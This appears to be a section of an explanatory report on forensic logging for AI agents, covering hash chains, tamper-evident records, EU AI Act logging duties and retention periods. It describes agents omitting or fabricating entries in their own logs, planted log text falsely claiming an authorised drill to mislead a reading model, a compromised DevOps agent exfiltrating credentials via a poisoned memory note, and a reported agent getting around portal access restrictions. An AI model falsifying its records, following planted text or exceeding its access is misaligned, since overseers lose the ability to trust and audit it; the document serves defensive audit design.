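An investigator can find some gaps in the records by comparing logs from different layers. If the network log has five uploads and the tool log has four, one upload is missing from the tool log or came from another program. Numbering events at their source also exposes gaps, as long as the recorder assigned a number before it lost the event.

An agent that can write to its own log can leave things out or make them up. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the log kept by an agent's own software contained 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain, a common protection against tampering, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A separate program, such as a gateway in front of the tools, should therefore keep the main record, and the agent's account should have no permission to write to it.

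Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of related events or put them in different 15-minute windows, so the investigator notes each clock's error at the start.

Text that an attacker plants in a log, like the false claims of an authorised drill in the cross-session benchmark, can mislead a language model that reads it. ANCHOR's threat model excludes manipulation of the language model, so its results don't measure this risk. A sensible precaution is to require an event identifier for every statement in the model's report, have a person or a simple program check it against the original record, and accept an approval only if it appears in the permission system's log.

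### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Suppose the company's log contains the three entries below, which use short, invented hashes, and the thief later changes the first one.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
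|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads db.conf | 7c1e | Agent reads README | a3d0 |
| 2 | Agent writes summary.md | b904 | Unchanged | 51bb |
| 3 | Agent sends summary.md to an outside address | 2fa8 | Unchanged | e66f |

If the thief changes only the first entry's text, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, 7c1e. A thief who controls the whole log can recompute all three hashes to make the chain consistent again. But the chain then ends in e66f instead of 2fa8, so anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash can tell that the log was changed.

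That copy has to be stored where the thief can't reach it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes publishing such hashes on a blockchain, and mentions trusted timestamping services as one alternative. It notes that if the operator controls the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Entries added since the last outside copy can still be changed without detection, so a busy system should send a new copy every few minutes.

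The chain does not prove that an entry is true. If a compromised agent had written "Agent reads README" on Tuesday, that false entry would still have had a valid hash. The chain also does not prove that the log is complete. If the agent had never logged the upload, the chain would have ended at b904 and still been valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

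*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that one authentic record of an action, together with a complete list of permissions, can prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires an independent record that would have shown any violation. The DevOps company can prove the Friday upload from a single entry. To rule out other uploads, it needs something like the log of a network gateway that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

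### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act includes logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those with listed uses, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification (Annex III), and those that are part of certain regulated products (Annex I). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. The European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26* give the official wording of two of the three logging provisions, and the law firm Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the third.

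| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months; monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if it may present a risk |

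None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers quality management.

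An ordinary DevOps agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the company in the example may have no duty under these articles. Even if it did, the required logs might not be enough to reconstruct the attack. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It doesn't specifically require records of memory reads, parent identifiers or the origin of data, or a hash chain. A log that recorded every tool call but not the loading of note m8 could arguably comply and still lack a step in the middle of the attack path.

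Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. None of these would help trace a password through a summary.

### How long to keep the records

To reconstruct an attack from its first step, a company has to keep records for at least

retention period ≥ length of the attack + time until discovery

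The DevOps attack lasted four days, from Monday to Friday, but discovery can take much longer. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. The agency responsible was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. After the same delay, the DevOps company would need 88 days of records to cover the whole attack. A 30-day retention limit would have erased all five sessions, while the AI Act's six-month retention period would cover them with about three months to spare.

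Longer retention also exposes more people, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong. Articles 19 and 26 make the six-month minimum subject to data protection law, so the minimum doesn't justify keeping every prompt in full.

A company that stores the full text separately can delete it sooner than the rest of the record. Identifiers, permission decisions and data labels are enough to trace the path from db.conf to the upload, and keeping them for a year would cover most attacks that are discovered late. In this example, keeping the full text for about 90 days would have been just enough.

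Encryption lets a company keep text readable for a shorter period than the rest of the record without breaking the hash chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and can disclose single events to an auditor. If the chain covers the encrypted text and each day's text has its own key, the company can delete each key after 90 days. Nobody can then read that day's prompts, but the chain can still be verified. If the sessions involved in an alarm have separate keys, the company can keep those keys and delete the rest on schedule.
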